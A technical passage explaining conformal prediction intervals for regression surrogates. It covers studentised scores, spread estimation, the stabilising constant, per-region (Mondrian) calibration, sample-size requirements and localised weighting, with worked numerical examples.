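A studentised score divides each absolute residual by an estimate of how large the model's errors usually are at that input. An error of 40 hours then counts as small where errors of 50 hours are common, and as large where they rarely exceed 10. The estimate is a fitted function σ̂(x), the spread estimate, and the score is

|y − f(x)| / (σ̂(x) + γ).

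The stabilising constant γ is zero or a small positive number that keeps the divisor away from zero. The rest of split conformal prediction stays the same, so the threshold q is still the k-th smallest calibration score. A value y has a score of at most q exactly when it lies within q(σ̂(x) + γ) of the prediction, so the interval at x has half-width q(σ̂(x) + γ).

The half-width now varies with the input. Suppose γ is zero, q is 2, and the spread estimate for the lifetime surrogate is 10 hours under ordinary conditions and 40 hours under extreme ones. The half-widths are then 20 and 80 hours, and the engineer can compare each with the tolerance τ without running another simulation.

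In the earlier example with two equally common regions, the errors had standard deviations of 1 in A and 3 in B. If σ̂ equals these true values, the scaled errors are standard normal in both regions and q converges to 1.64. The half-widths are then 1.64 in A and 4.93 in B, which give exactly 90% coverage in each region. At a tolerance of either 2 or 4, the engineer now correctly accepts A and rejects B.

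### Average coverage holds for any spread estimate

The rank argument only requires the user to fix the score before looking at the calibration set. A studentised score meets this requirement if σ̂ is fitted on other data, so average coverage is at least 1−α however inaccurate σ̂ is.

Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman (2014), in *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours*, conclude from this that even a totally wrong score can make the intervals useless but never misleading, but this is true only of average coverage. If the values of σ̂ were swapped, with 3 in the easy region A and 1 in the hard region B, average coverage would still be 90%. The half-width, however, would be 11.5 in A and 3.85 in B, and a fifth of the true values in B would fall outside their intervals. A user who trusted the model wherever the intervals were narrow would therefore trust it in B, the harder region.

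The guarantee requires σ̂ to be independent of the calibration residuals. In the extreme case, a very flexible σ̂ fits every calibration residual exactly, so with γ at zero every calibration score is 1. Then q is 1 whatever the target level, and it has no connection to the errors on new inputs.

### The stabilising constant

Without γ, an input where σ̂ is close to zero can have a very large score. If σ̂ is 0.01 and the residual is 1, the score is 100. With 19 calibration samples and a 90% target, q is the eighteenth smallest score, so two such inputs are enough to make q very large and widen the intervals everywhere. A new input with σ̂ close to zero has the opposite problem, because its interval has almost no width.

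A floor of this kind also helps in theory. In *Split Conformal Interval Length Under Huber Contamination*, Zhang, Zhang and He (2026) study how corrupted training and calibration samples change interval length. To extend their bounds to studentised scores, they have to assume that the fitted spread never falls below some positive value.

But a larger γ also makes the intervals more alike in width, because the divisor varies less between inputs. As γ grows, the method approaches plain split conformal prediction. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, warn of strong bias if γ is not carefully tuned, especially where the true variance is small compared with γ. The table shows the effect of γ in the two-region example, with a 90% coverage target and enough calibration samples to estimate q precisely.

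| Divisor in A and in B | Half-width in A | Half-width in B | Coverage in A | Coverage in B | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (no spread estimate) | 3.85 | 3.85 | 99.99% | 80% | 3.85 |
| 1 and 3 (true spread, γ = 0) | 1.64 | 4.93 | 90% | 90% | 3.29 |
| 1.1 and 3.1 (true spread, γ = 0.1) | 1.70 | 4.79 | 91% | 89% | 3.24 |
| 2 and 4 (true spread, γ = 1) | 2.09 | 4.18 | 96% | 84% | 3.14 |
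| 1 and 9 (variance instead of spread) | 1.28 | 11.5 | 80% | 99.99% | 6.41 |

Setting γ to a tenth of the smaller spread does little harm here, but setting it equal to the smaller spread undoes more than half of the correction in B's coverage. Dividing by the variance, as in the last row, overcorrects because the variance is in squared units, and this moves the low coverage from B to A.

Since γ is in the same units as σ̂, no default value suits every problem. The Python package *crepes* (Boström, 2022), which implements conformal regression, uses 0.01 by default. In the paper's example, house prices are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the plain 95% intervals have a median half-width of 0.030. If the errors were normal, their mean absolute size would be about 0.012, so a γ of 0.01 would nearly double a typical divisor. It is safer to set γ as a small fraction of the typical σ̂, and to do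 so before calibration.

### Mean or median absolute deviation

Lei and colleagues divide by the conditional mean absolute deviation, the average size of the error at a given input. They call it MAD, which elsewhere in statistics usually means the median absolute deviation. They preferred the mean absolute deviation to the standard deviation because it exists for some heavy-tailed distributions that have no standard deviation.

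With unlimited data and errors of the same shape everywhere, the choice of spread measure doesn't affect the interval widths. For normal errors, the mean absolute deviation is 0.80 times the standard deviation, and the median absolute deviation is 0.67 times. Multiplying σ̂ by a constant c divides every score, and therefore q, by c, so the half-width qσ̂(x) doesn't change. In the two-region example, the mean absolute deviations are 0.80 and 2.39, q rises to 2.06, and the half-widths are still 1.64 and 4.93. The cancellation is exact only if γ is zero, because a positive γ has more influence when σ̂ is smaller.

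A user can estimate some of these measures more precisely than others. For m normal errors, the squared relative standard error is about 0.50/m for the standard deviation, 0.57/m for the mean absolute deviation and 1.36/m for the median absolute deviation. The efficiency relative to the standard deviation is therefore about 88% for the mean absolute deviation (0.50/0.57) and 37% for the median absolute deviation (0.50/1.36).

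With 20 residuals in a region, the standard error is 16% for the standard deviation, 17% for the mean absolute deviation and 26% for the median absolute deviation. The median absolute deviation is only as precise as a standard deviation computed from about seven residuals. Suppose that by chance the estimate is one standard error too low in region A and one too high in region B. Coverage is then 84% in A and 95% in B with the mean absolute deviation, and 82% in A and 98% in B with the median absolute deviation.

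The median is more robust to outliers than the mean. The engineer's 19 residuals have a mean of 21.5 hours and a median of 16. If the largest were 8,800 hours instead of 88, the mean would jump to 480 and the median would stay at 16. This is useful if the huge residual comes from a crashed simulation, but if it is a real failure of the surrogate, the median hides an error the user wants to find.

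The mean absolute deviation seems the better default for small samples. It is only slightly less precise than the standard deviation when errors are normal, and it is more precise when they follow the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. The median makes sense when some labels are likely to be wrong and there are enough residuals to make up for its low efficiency.

### Ways to fit the spread estimate

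σ̂ can be estimated without any data beyond the training set. Lei and colleagues fit f first, then fit σ̂ to the absolute residuals on the same training samples. They tested this on 1,000 simulated samples whose noise grew in proportion to the single input. They trained on half of the samples and used smoothing splines for both functions. At a 90% target, the studentised intervals had an average length of 1.105, compared with 1.247 for the plain method. Average coverage was close to 90% for both, but only the studentised intervals kept roughly that level across the whole range of inputs.

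A smoothing spline follows its training data fairly loosely, but a large neural network may fit them almost perfectly, and its training residuals then contain little information about its errors on new inputs. If the residuals are too small by the same factor everywhere, the factor cancels. It doesn't cancel if it varies between regions, as it may when the model memorises a few isolated training samples in a sparse region and predicts badly between them. If B's training residuals shrank to a third of the size of its real errors while A's did not shrink, σ̂ would be the same in both regions and the half-width would again be 3.85 everywhere.

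Held-out residuals avoid this bias. The user sets aside labelled samples that belong to neither the training set nor the calibration set, and fits σ̂ to the model's errors on them. This also works when the training data are unavailable, but it leaves fewer samples for calibration.

A simple estimate of the difficulty at x is the average absolute residual of the k nearest samples. Boström's package rescales every input variable to the same range and uses five neighbours by default. The house price example takes the neighbours' residuals from the calibration set itself, so the simple argument for average coverage doesn't apply. Coverage on the test half was 94.9% at a 95% target, which suggests that the reuse did little harm there. A later section considers whether it is safe with few samples.

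When f averages many models, such as the trees of a random forest, σ̂ can be the ensemble's disagreement, measured as the spread of the individual predictions. This needs no extra labels. *Accelerating difficulty estimation for conformal regression forests* (Boström, Linusson and colleagues, 2017) investigates this measure as a faster alternative to searching for neighbours. However, disagreement can be low where errors are large. Trees that learned from the same data can all make the same mistake, and they can agree closely on an average price in a district where actual prices vary a lot.

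On the house prices, the 95% intervals averaged 0.059 wide with the plain method, 0.052 with nearest neighbours and 0.056 with ensemble disagreement. This is one dataset, and γ probably put disagreement at a disadvantage. The package measures disagreement by the variance, so trees whose predictions have a standard deviation of 0.03 give a σ̂ of 0.0009, which is less than a tenth of γ and leaves the divisor almost constant.

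Some models learn to estimate spread along with the prediction. Dewolf and colleagues describe mean-variance estimators, which output a mean and a standard deviation for each input. These models learn both by maximum likelihood, usually assuming normal errors, but the conformal guarantee doesn't depend on that assumption. A user who already has a trained f with a single output would need to train another model to use this approach.

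### How many samples the spread estimate needs

Studentising does not change how many calibration samples the threshold q needs, because the earlier counts hold for any continuous score. Any labelled samples used for σ̂ are additional.

For normal errors, an exact calculation shows the effect of using too few of these samples. If σ̂ is the root mean square of k fresh residuals from inputs with the same true spread, the error divided by σ̂ follows Student's t distribution with k degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. The table assumes a 90% target, γ at zero, many separate neighbourhoods and a calibration set large enough to estimate q precisely. Dividing by the true spread instead of σ̂ would give a q of 1.64.

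| Residuals behind each estimate, k | Threshold q | Extra width on average | Variation in half-width from noise alone | One neighbourhood in ten has coverage below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.02 | 17% | 32% | 75% |
| 10 | 1.81 | 7% | 23% | 79% |
| 20 | 1.72 | 4% | 16% | 83% |
| 50 | 1.68 | 1% | 10% | 85% |

With five residuals per estimate, two inputs where the model is equally good can easily have half-widths that differ by a third, which makes any ranking of regions unreliable. Average width is less of a problem, since it is already close to its ideal value at k = 20.

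These counts are per neighbourhood, so ten separate regions with 20 residuals each need 200 samples. A simpler σ̂ needs fewer because it shares information between regions. For example, if the logarithm of the spread is linear in one input variable, maximum likelihood with 40 normal errors estimates the spread with a standard error of about 11% at the centre of the data and 16% one standard deviation away. This saving depends on the relationship being roughly linear. If the spread jumps at some critical temperature, the fitted line smooths over the jump.

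### When coverage holds in every region

Average coverage is at least 1−α for any σ̂, but guaranteeing this level in each region requires a condition on the data. Dewolf and colleagues prove that, for independent samples, it is enough for the scores to have the same distribution in every region. Coverage in a region is the probability that a score there is at most q, so if the distribution is the same everywhere, this probability equals average coverage.

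For studentised scores with γ at zero, the condition holds if the data follow the form

y = μ(x) + σ(x)ε,

where the random term ε has the same distribution at every x, and f and σ̂ match μ and σ. The distribution of ε can be of any kind, and it doesn't have to be symmetric. In other words, the errors may grow or shrink from one region to another but must keep their shape.

Dewolf and colleagues also show that the condition still holds if σ̂ is wrong by a constant factor, or if f has a bias that is the same multiple of σ̂ everywhere. A bias of constant size breaks the condition, because it shifts the scores more where the spread is small.

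A deterministic simulation returns the same y every time it is run at the same x, so a surrogate's interval at a given input either contains the true value or doesn't. The condition then has to apply to the distribution of scaled errors over the inputs in each region. For example, the surrogate's scaled errors should have the same distribution over ordinary operating conditions as over extreme ones.

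*Regression Trees for Fast and Adaptive Prediction Intervals* (Cabezas, Otto and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which even a perfect σ̂ fails. For x below 1, y follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. For x from 1 to 2, y follows a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which is a rounded hump with no tails. The scale is set to make the mean absolute deviation 0.1875 in both halves, so dividing by it gives studentised intervals of the same width everywhere. But 90% coverage requires a half-width of 0.43 in the Laplace half and 0.36 in the Beta half.

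This proves that a correct mean absolute deviation doesn't guarantee the target coverage in each region, but the discrepancy is modest at a 90% target. If the two halves are equally common, the shared half-width is 0.39 and coverage is 87% in one half and 93% in the other. At a 99% target, all the misses fall in the Laplace half, where the miss rate is 2%, twice the intended rate.

Cabezas and colleagues give another example for the standard deviation, a mixture of two normal distributions whose centres move apart as x grows while the total variance stays fixed. If the centres move as far apart as possible while the mixture keeps a single peak, coverage at a 90% target differs by less than one percentage point between the two ends of the x range.

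Occasional large failures are a more serious threat. Suppose a surrogate is almost exact for 85% of the inputs in one region and off by 6.7 units for the rest. In another, equally common region, its errors are normally distributed. Both regions can have a mean absolute deviation of 1. The studentised half-width is then 2.5 in both, but coverage is 85% in the region with the failures and 95% in the other. A surrogate that misses an abrupt change, such as the onset of turbulence, could behave like this.

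Dewolf and colleagues suggest checking the condition by plotting the distribution of calibration scores separately for each region. If the curves coincide around the target level, one threshold should work in every region. They also describe a bootstrap test for a difference between the relevant percentiles. Small calibration sets limit both checks. With 20 scores in a region, the share below q has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, so either check can miss a real shortfall.

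The choice of regions also matters for this check. Dewolf and colleagues simulated normal data whose standard deviation was a tenth of the mean, and sorted the inputs into three equal groups by variance. Plain split conformal prediction had coverage of 95%, 90% and 86% in the low-, middle- and high-variance groups. Scores studentised with the true standard deviation gave coverage between 89.8% and 90.5% in every group.

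They then distorted σ̂ so that it was much too large for many of the low-noise inputs, a fault they had seen in most of the methods they fitted to synthetic data. When they regrouped the inputs by this distorted estimate, studentised coverage ranged from 89% to 93%, while the plain method covered 90.5% of each group. The plain method appeared to improve only because the distorted estimate had mixed easy and hard inputs in two of the groups, so their coverage errors averaged out. A user who tests regional coverage should therefore define the regions by the inputs themselves, such as by operating temperature, instead of relying only on σ̂.

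Dewolf and colleagues also tested four kinds of model on six real datasets with between 372 and 9,568 samples. With a single threshold, coverage in the three groups was often well above or below 90%, including when the scores were studentised, and the direction varied between datasets and models. They could not tell whether poor intervals or samples sorted into the wrong groups caused this, because checking a variance estimate properly requires several labels at nearly the same input.

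### What a poor spread estimate does to the intervals

In *Mondrian conformal regressors*, Boström and Johansson (2020) found on both synthetic and real data that interval widths varied more when σ̂ contained less information about the errors, rather than becoming equal as in the plain method. Some intervals were several times larger than the largest error observed until then.

Boström's (2022) tutorial slides, *Conformal Regressors and Predictive Systems*, illustrate this with a simple simulation. The model's error is n × u, where n is a standard normal number and u is uniform between 0 and 1. The simulation compares a good spread estimate, |n|, with a useless one, the absolute value of an unrelated normal number, using γ = 0.01 for both. The calibration and test sets each have 10,000 samples, so a shortage of calibration data cannot explain the result.

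These distributions also determine the average half-width at a 90% target, which is about 0.71 with the good estimate, 0.97 with the plain method and 2.35 with the useless estimate. A σ̂ that is pure noise therefore makes the intervals 2.4 times as wide as they are without σ̂. This happens because some inputs have a σ̂ far below their actual error, which produces very large scores. To cover enough of these inputs, q has to rise to 2.9, and q multiplies σ̂ at every input, including those where σ̂ was already too large.

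Real spread estimates are rarely this bad, but some are bad enough to make the intervals worse. Cabezas and colleagues compared studentised and plain scores on 12 public datasets, using a measure that penalises both wide intervals and misses. Studentised scores did better on eight datasets and worse on four, all of which were among the six smallest, where σ̂ is hardest to learn. When the noise is constant, Lei and colleagues expect some loss from estimating σ̂, though it was small in their simulation.

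Wildly varying widths are therefore not evidence that the model's reliability varies. Before using them to rank regions, the user should check on separate labelled data that errors are larger where σ̂ is larger. To fix this problem, Boström and Johansson use σ̂ only to sort the calibration samples into groups, then compute a separate threshold from the plain residuals in each group. No half-width can then exceed the largest error observed in calibration, but each group needs enough calibration samples of its own.

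### The shortest intervals use a different score

Even with the true spread, studentised scores don't give the shortest intervals on average. In August 2026, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas proved in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that, for any number of samples, conformal prediction with the score 1/p(y | x) (where p(y | x) is the true probability density of y at input x) gives the smallest expected length among all methods that guarantee average coverage for exchangeable data. They note that others had already reached this conclusion, and offer a simpler proof.

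For normal errors, taking the logarithm of this score and dropping a constant gives

(y − f(x))² / (2σ(x)²) + log σ(x).

Without its log σ(x) term, this score would rank samples exactly as the studentised score does. The term raises the score where the spread is large, which makes intervals narrower there and wider in easy regions. This reduces their average width, because widening an interval by a given amount captures more true values where those values lie close together. In the simulated example of Tibshirani and colleagues, with 500 samples and the true mean and spread, the studentised intervals were on average about 12.5% wider than the optimal ones.

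The smaller average width comes with a loss of regional coverage, as Tibshirani and colleagues acknowledge. In the two-region example, the optimal half-widths are 2.04 in A and 4.22 in B, an average of 3.13 compared with 3.29 for the studentised score. Coverage is 96% in A and 84% in B. The γ = 1 row in the earlier table is very close to this solution, so its average half-width is smaller than with the true spread alone. A γ chosen to minimise average width can therefore lower coverage in the hard region.

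Average width is a poor criterion for choosing a score when the aim is to learn where the model can be trusted. The score that minimises average width gives B a half-width of 4.22, so an engineer with a tolerance of 4.5 would accept B, although 13% of the errors there exceed the tolerance. The studentised score gives a half-width of 4.93, so the engineer would correctly reject B. With more extreme differences between regions, minimising average width can make the intervals empty throughout a region, as would happen in B if it held only a twentieth of the inputs and its errors had a standard deviation above about 6.5.

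## How many samples does it take to calibrate each region separately?

Region-by-region calibration needs no spread estimate. The user divides the input space into regions and runs split conformal prediction separately in each one. Each region needs as many samples as a single threshold would, so ten regions need ten times as many. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues note that small calibration sets are common in surrogate modelling when the aim is to measure the error in different regions.

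The literature usually calls the method Mondrian conformal prediction. It has four steps.

1. Fix a partition of the input space, without looking at the calibration scores.
2. Sort the calibration samples into the regions. Let n_j be the number that fall in region j.
3. In each region, compute k_j = ⌈(n_j+1)(1−α)⌉ and take the k_j-th smallest score there as the threshold q_j. If k_j exceeds n_j, the threshold is infinite.
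4. Give each new input the threshold of the region it falls in.

If the samples are exchangeable, the rank argument also holds within each region, so average coverage is at least 1−α in every region. Vovk proved this for the split method in 2012. In the earlier example with two equally common regions, the thresholds converge to 1.64 in A and 4.93 in B, the same values as with a perfect spread estimate.

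The regions are independent of one another, so the user can choose different settings for each. Vovk points out that different regions may call for different error rates. An engineer could ask for 95% coverage where a wrong prediction is dangerous, which takes at least 19 samples, and 80% elsewhere, which takes at least four. Dewolf and colleagues add that each region can also use its own kind of score.

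Coverage inside a region is still an average, so it can be too low for the hard inputs if the region also contains easy ones.

### Two hundred samples in ten regions

Suppose an engineer has 200 calibration samples, with 20 in each of ten equally common regions. At a 95% target, k is ⌈21 × 0.95⌉ = 20, so each region's threshold is its largest score. One bad prediction in a region then sets the half-width for a tenth of all inputs.

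At a 90% target, each region's threshold is the nineteenth smallest of its 20 scores. Its coverage has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points and a 39% chance of being below 90%, so the engineer should expect about four of the ten regions to have coverage below the target. In half of all calibration sets, the worst region has coverage below 80%.

The half-widths are noisy too. With normal errors, a half-width computed from 20 scores varies by about 20% from one calibration set to another. Two regions where the model is equally good can easily have half-widths that differ by a quarter, so a small difference is weak evidence that the model is better in one region than in another. A threefold difference, like the one between A and B, would still stand out.

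### Claims about every region at once

With 29 calibration samples in a region, using the largest score as the threshold gives 95% confidence that coverage there is at least 90%. That confidence does not extend to ten regions together, because each has a 4.7% chance of falling below 90% coverage, so the chance that at least one does is 38%.

The Bonferroni correction handles this by dividing the accepted risk among the regions. The probability that at least one region has coverage below 90% is at most the sum of the regions' separate probabilities, so a total risk of 5% allows each of the ten regions a risk of 0.5%. If a region's threshold is the largest of its n calibration scores, its coverage is below 90% with probability 0.9^n. This is 0.52% for n = 50 and 0.46% for n = 51, so each region needs 51 samples, or 510 in all. Because the regions share no calibration samples, we can also calculate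 the joint risk exactly for independent draws. That calculation also requires 51 samples per region, so the correction adds none here.

| Number of regions | Total for finite 90% intervals | Total for 95% confidence in each region separately | Total for 95% confidence in all regions at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 29 | 29 |
| 2 | 18 | 58 | 72 |
| 5 | 45 | 145 | 220 |
| 10 | 90 | 290 | 510 |
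| 20 | 180 | 580 | 1,140 |

The number of samples needed per region grows slowly, from 29 for one region to 57 for twenty, so the total grows mainly because there are more regions to fill. The intervals also get wider. If the errors are normal, the largest of 51 scores is typically about 50% larger than the half-width needed for exact 90% coverage.

These totals assume that the engineer can place the same number of samples in each region. Random sampling gives uneven counts, so it takes roughly 700 random samples to be 95% sure that all ten regions have at least 51. With the original 200 samples, the largest score in each region supports the weaker joint claim that coverage is at least 77% in all ten regions.

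### A region with five samples

Real inputs are rarely spread evenly across regions. Suppose one region, such as very high temperatures, holds 2.5% of the inputs, so that five of the 200 calibration samples land there. At a 90% target, k is ⌈6 × 0.9⌉ = 6, but the region has only five scores, so its interval is infinite.

An infinite interval is useless as a prediction, but it correctly shows that five samples cannot support a 90% guarantee. Software that caps k at the number of scores would use the largest of the five residuals as the threshold instead. That threshold covers 5/6 of the region on average, or 83%, with a 59% chance of covering less than 90% and a 5% chance of covering less than 55%. A single threshold for all 200 samples would look more reliable but might cover the region even less, since the average guarantee allows a region this rare to have no coverage at all.

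The best remedy is more samples from that region. Random sampling across all regions takes 360 samples to put an average of nine there and 1,160 to put 29. An engineer who can choose what to simulate needs only four more runs in the region for a finite interval, or 24 more for the 95%-confident claim. Adding runs to one region is valid because its guarantee depends only on the samples inside it. The new runs must still resemble the future inputs in that region, so the engineer should draw them at random from the conditions expected there.

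### Where to draw the boundaries

Domain knowledge is the natural starting point for choosing regions. An engineer who knows that the flow becomes turbulent above some speed can put a boundary there, and the guarantee then applies to a condition that colleagues recognise. But the number of regions grows quickly with the number of input variables. Dividing each of five variables into three levels gives 243 regions, which need 2,187 samples for finite 90% intervals. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) has the same problem with models whose inputs may lack some types of data. It calibrates separately for each combination of types that can be present, and five types give 31 combinations.

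Another option is to sort the inputs by a single number and cut the list into bins of equal size, so no region is rare. The number can be the prediction itself. *Mondrian conformal predictive distributions* does this for regression forests, and its intervals were as tight as those from studentised scores. The number can also be an estimate of difficulty, as in the method of Boström and Johansson from the previous section. *Conformal Regression with Reject Option* (2024) uses two bins of estimated difficulty and makes no predictions in the harder one, so only the easier bin needs enough calibration samples.

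Even several hundred calibration samples can be too few when they are split into many bins. Cabezas and colleagues used 30 difficulty bins at a 90% target and found that coverage was too high on the smaller datasets. On the concrete strength data they had 412 calibration samples, or about 14 per bin. With 13 or 14 samples in a bin, the threshold is the bin's largest score, and average coverage is 93%.

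Bins based on predicted value or difficulty also may not match any region the user cares about. Each bin may contain both ordinary and extreme conditions, and coverage is guaranteed only on average across the bin.

Cabezas and colleagues instead choose the regions based on the errors. They argue that the ideal partition puts two inputs in the same region exactly when the residuals have the same distribution at both, however far apart the inputs are. If the error distribution is the same everywhere, one region is enough. Their method, Locart, approximates this partition by fitting a regression tree that predicts the absolute residual from the inputs. The tree repeatedly splits the data on one variable at a time, with each split chosen to make the absolute residuals within each part as similar as possible. The final parts, called leaves, are boxes such as "temperature above 80 degrees and speed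 below 3", and each gets its own threshold.

They compared the approaches on simulated data with 20 input variables and 10,000 samples for training and calibration. Because they knew the true distribution, they could measure how far coverage at each input was from the 90% target. The table gives the average distance in percentage points.

| How the error spread behaves | Single threshold | 30 difficulty bins | Tree fitted to the residuals |
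|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Depends on one input, as does the mean | 6.6 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Depends on five inputs, as does the mean | 6.6 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Depends on one input, with a constant mean | 6.6 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

The tree did not make the results worse when the spread was constant, because it usually made no splits. It worked well when one variable determined the spread, but was hardly better than a single threshold when five variables did. The difficulty bins used the disagreement between the trees of a random forest, which indicated difficulty less reliably when the mean was constant.

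These results come from thousands of samples. Locart splits a part only if it contains at least 100 samples, so an engineer who sets aside 100 of 200 samples to build the tree would get at most one split. With so few samples, a sensible boundary based on domain knowledge is likely to be at least as good, and choosing it uses no samples.

### Why a learned partition needs care

The guarantee assumes that the user fixes the regions before looking at the calibration scores. *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (2026) states this condition for bin edges and clusters too. *More examples*, in the documentation of the Python package crepes, adds that the categories cannot use the true values, because these are unknown for new inputs.

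As an extreme case, suppose the errors have the same distribution everywhere, and a very flexible partition puts the ten smallest of 20 calibration scores in one region and the ten largest in another. Half of future inputs fall in each region. At a 90% target, the threshold in each region is the largest of its ten scores. In the first region, this is the tenth smallest of all 20, so it covers a new value with probability 10/21, or 48%. In the second, coverage is 20/21, or 95%. Overall coverage is therefore 71%, and the first region looks easy only because the partition put the smallest scores there.

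A tree that splits on one variable at a time cannot sort the scores this freely, but it still tends to choose splits that separate high scores from low ones by chance. The simplest protection is to use separate data for the tree and the thresholds. Locart randomly divides the calibration set in two, builds the tree on one part and computes the thresholds on the other, which gives the full guarantee in every leaf. Cabezas and colleagues say that users can skip this division in practice because Locart performed well without it, but their smallest calibration set had 412 samples, so this is little evidence that skipping it is safe with 50.

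*Adaptive Uncertainty Quantification for Generative AI* (Kim, O'Hagan and Ročková, 2025) uses all the calibration samples both to fit the tree that defines the regions and to calibrate each region. If the tree were fitted to the calibration samples and the new sample together, they would all be exchangeable within each leaf, and the coverage guarantee would hold. The guarantee therefore nearly holds if the tree is stable, meaning that adding one sample rarely changes it.

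Their tree is designed for this. It splits only at the midpoint of a box, so the position of a split doesn't depend on the data. It chooses the split that most reduces the range of the scores, meaning the largest minus the smallest. A new sample in the middle of the range leaves this choice alone. It can change the tree only if its score is extreme for its box, or if it brings a box up to the minimum size for splitting. With n calibration samples, at least m in each leaf and at most K leaves, the probability of a change is at most

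δ = 2/m + exp(−((n+1)/K − m)),

and average coverage in each leaf is at least 1−α−δ.

With 200 samples, at least 20 per leaf and at most five leaves, the second term is negligible and δ is 10 percentage points, so the guarantee at a 90% target drops to 80%. With at least 50 samples per leaf and at most three leaves, δ is 4 points and the guarantee is 86%. Kim and colleagues suggest raising the target by δ to make up for the loss. This works with the 50-sample minimum, but with the 20-sample minimum it would mean a target of 100%.

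The actual loss seems to be smaller than the bound. On eight datasets with 499 to 22,864 calibration samples, the tree's overall coverage was 86% to 90% at a 90% target, compared with 89% to 92% for a single threshold. The two lowest figures came from simulated data with 499 samples. All the coverage figures are averages over five runs and all leaves, so they don't show coverage in the worst leaf.

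With 200 samples and five equal leaves, using separate samples to fit the tree and set the thresholds leaves 20 scores per threshold, while using the same samples for both leaves 40. Reusing the samples reduces the standard deviation of regional coverage from about 6 percentage points to 4.6, if we ignore the effect of fitting the tree to the same scores. This gain is modest, and reuse weakens the coverage guarantee by ten percentage points.

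### Remedies for small regions

Rounding k up to a whole number raises average coverage above the target, noticeably so in small regions. With 18 samples and a 90% target, (n+1)(1−α) is 17.1, so the threshold is the eighteenth score and average coverage is 94.7%. *Handling Small Calibration Sets in Mondrian Inductive Conformal Regressors* (Johansson, Ahlberg and colleagues, 2015) and *Modifications to p-Values of Conformal Predictors* (Carlsson, Ahlberg and colleagues, 2015) address this with interpolation. In its simplest form, interpolation would put the threshold here a tenth of the way from the seventeenth score to the eighteenth.

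Rounding up and interpolating can give very different half-widths. If the engineer with the lifetime surrogate had lost the smallest of the 19 residuals, the two largest of the remaining 18 would be 47 and 88 hours. Rounding up would give a half-width of 88 hours, and interpolating would give 51.

With interpolation, the coverage guarantee no longer holds for every error distribution, but the possible loss is limited. Average coverage is at least that of the lower of the two scores, which here is 17/19, or 89.5%. With 12 samples, the minimum is 11/13, or 85%. If large scores become steadily rarer, as they do with normal errors, average coverage stays at or above the target. It can fall below the target when the errors have a gap, for example because most predictions are nearly exact and a few are badly wrong. In experiments by Carlsson and colleagues, error rates with interpolation corresponded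 well to the target.

Interpolation cannot help with the region that has five samples, because there is no larger score to interpolate towards. It also does not reduce the variation between calibration sets.

Merging small regions does both, but weakens the guarantee. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* suggests merging combinations that differ in few data types, and acknowledges that the guarantee then applies only to the merged group. This matters more when the regions are more different. If the engineer merges the five-sample region with a neighbour that has 15 samples, the rare region makes up about a quarter of the merged one. By the earlier α/δ limit, with δ now a quarter, the rare region's miss rate could be as high as 40%. If the errors in the two regions have the same distribution, the merged region's guarantee also holds for each of them.

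Merging regions with similar errors therefore makes sense, even if they are not neighbours. Ding and colleagues did this in 2023 for classifiers with many classes. But judging similarity from the calibration scores has the same problem as learning the partition, and five scores are too few to judge it well. Merging regions on physical grounds avoids the first problem.

A third remedy, partial pooling, pulls each regional threshold towards the overall one. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, tried this on a classification task, predicting how Americans rate the impact of AI on a five-point scale. The target coverage was 90%, and the 12 groups, defined by race and education, each had between 32 and 355 calibration respondents. With a single threshold, the gap between the best- and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points over 100 random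 splits. Separate thresholds widened the gap to 14.7 points, while partial pooling reduced it to 13.3.

Rafe and Das conclude that separate calibration does not dependably even out coverage between groups. But the gap is a noisy measure. The test groups were about as small as the calibration groups, and a rough calculation suggests that counting noise alone would produce a gap of about 12 points even if every group's true coverage were exactly 90%. Averaged over the splits, the single threshold's coverage ranged from 86.7% to 92.3% across groups, so there was little unevenness to correct. The worst-covered group had 45 respondents, and the coverage of a threshold calibrated on that many has a standard deviation of about 4 points, more than the group's shortfall from 90%.

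Separate thresholds are worth using when the difference in coverage between regions is larger than the noise from calibrating each region on fewer samples. In the two-region example, a single threshold leaves coverage in B 10 points below the target. A threshold calibrated on 20 samples from B achieves the target coverage on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points.

Partial pooling would be the wrong choice there. Rafe and Das give the regional threshold a weight of n_j/(n_j + 50), which is 0.29 for 20 samples, and the pooled threshold the rest. Even if both thresholds had their ideal values, the half-width in B would rise only from 3.85 to 4.16, and coverage from 80% to 83%. They offer no coverage guarantee for the method, and the method helps least where a small region is much harder than the rest.

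## How do methods that adapt at each input work, and how many samples do they need?

In region-by-region calibration, an input near a boundary may have most of its nearest calibration samples in another region. Localised conformal prediction avoids this by giving each input its own neighbourhood, in which closer calibration samples count for more. It needs no fewer samples than region-by-region calibration, because every neighbourhood must contain enough of them, and the total grows very quickly with the number of input variables. The main alternative, conformalised quantile regression, uses separate data to learn how wide the interval should be at each input, so a single threshold is again enough for all inputs.

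### Weighting calibration samples by closeness

The basic version of localised conformal prediction computes a threshold q(x) for a new input x in four steps.

1. Choose a kernel, a function that gives a calibration sample less weight the farther its input is from x. The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls. A box kernel gives weight 1 up to distance h and 0 beyond it. A Gaussian kernel gives 1 at x itself, 0.61 at distance h and 0.14 at distance 2h.
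2. Give the new input the weight for distance zero, which is 1. Its score is unknown, so treat it as infinite.
3. Divide all the weights by their total.
4. Sort the scores and add up their weights, starting from the smallest score. The threshold q(x) is the score at which the sum reaches 1−α.

With equal weights, this is plain split conformal prediction, and the infinite score has the same effect as the "+1" in the formula for k.

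Suppose 12 calibration samples have weight 1, another 10 have weight 0.5, and the rest have weight 0. The new input has weight 1, so the weights total 12 + 5 + 1 = 18. For a 90% target, the scores at or below the threshold must have a total weight of at least 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. The calibration weights total 17, so the scores above the threshold can have a total weight of at most 0.8. The threshold is therefore the second largest score if the largest has weight 0.5, and the largest score if it has weight 1.

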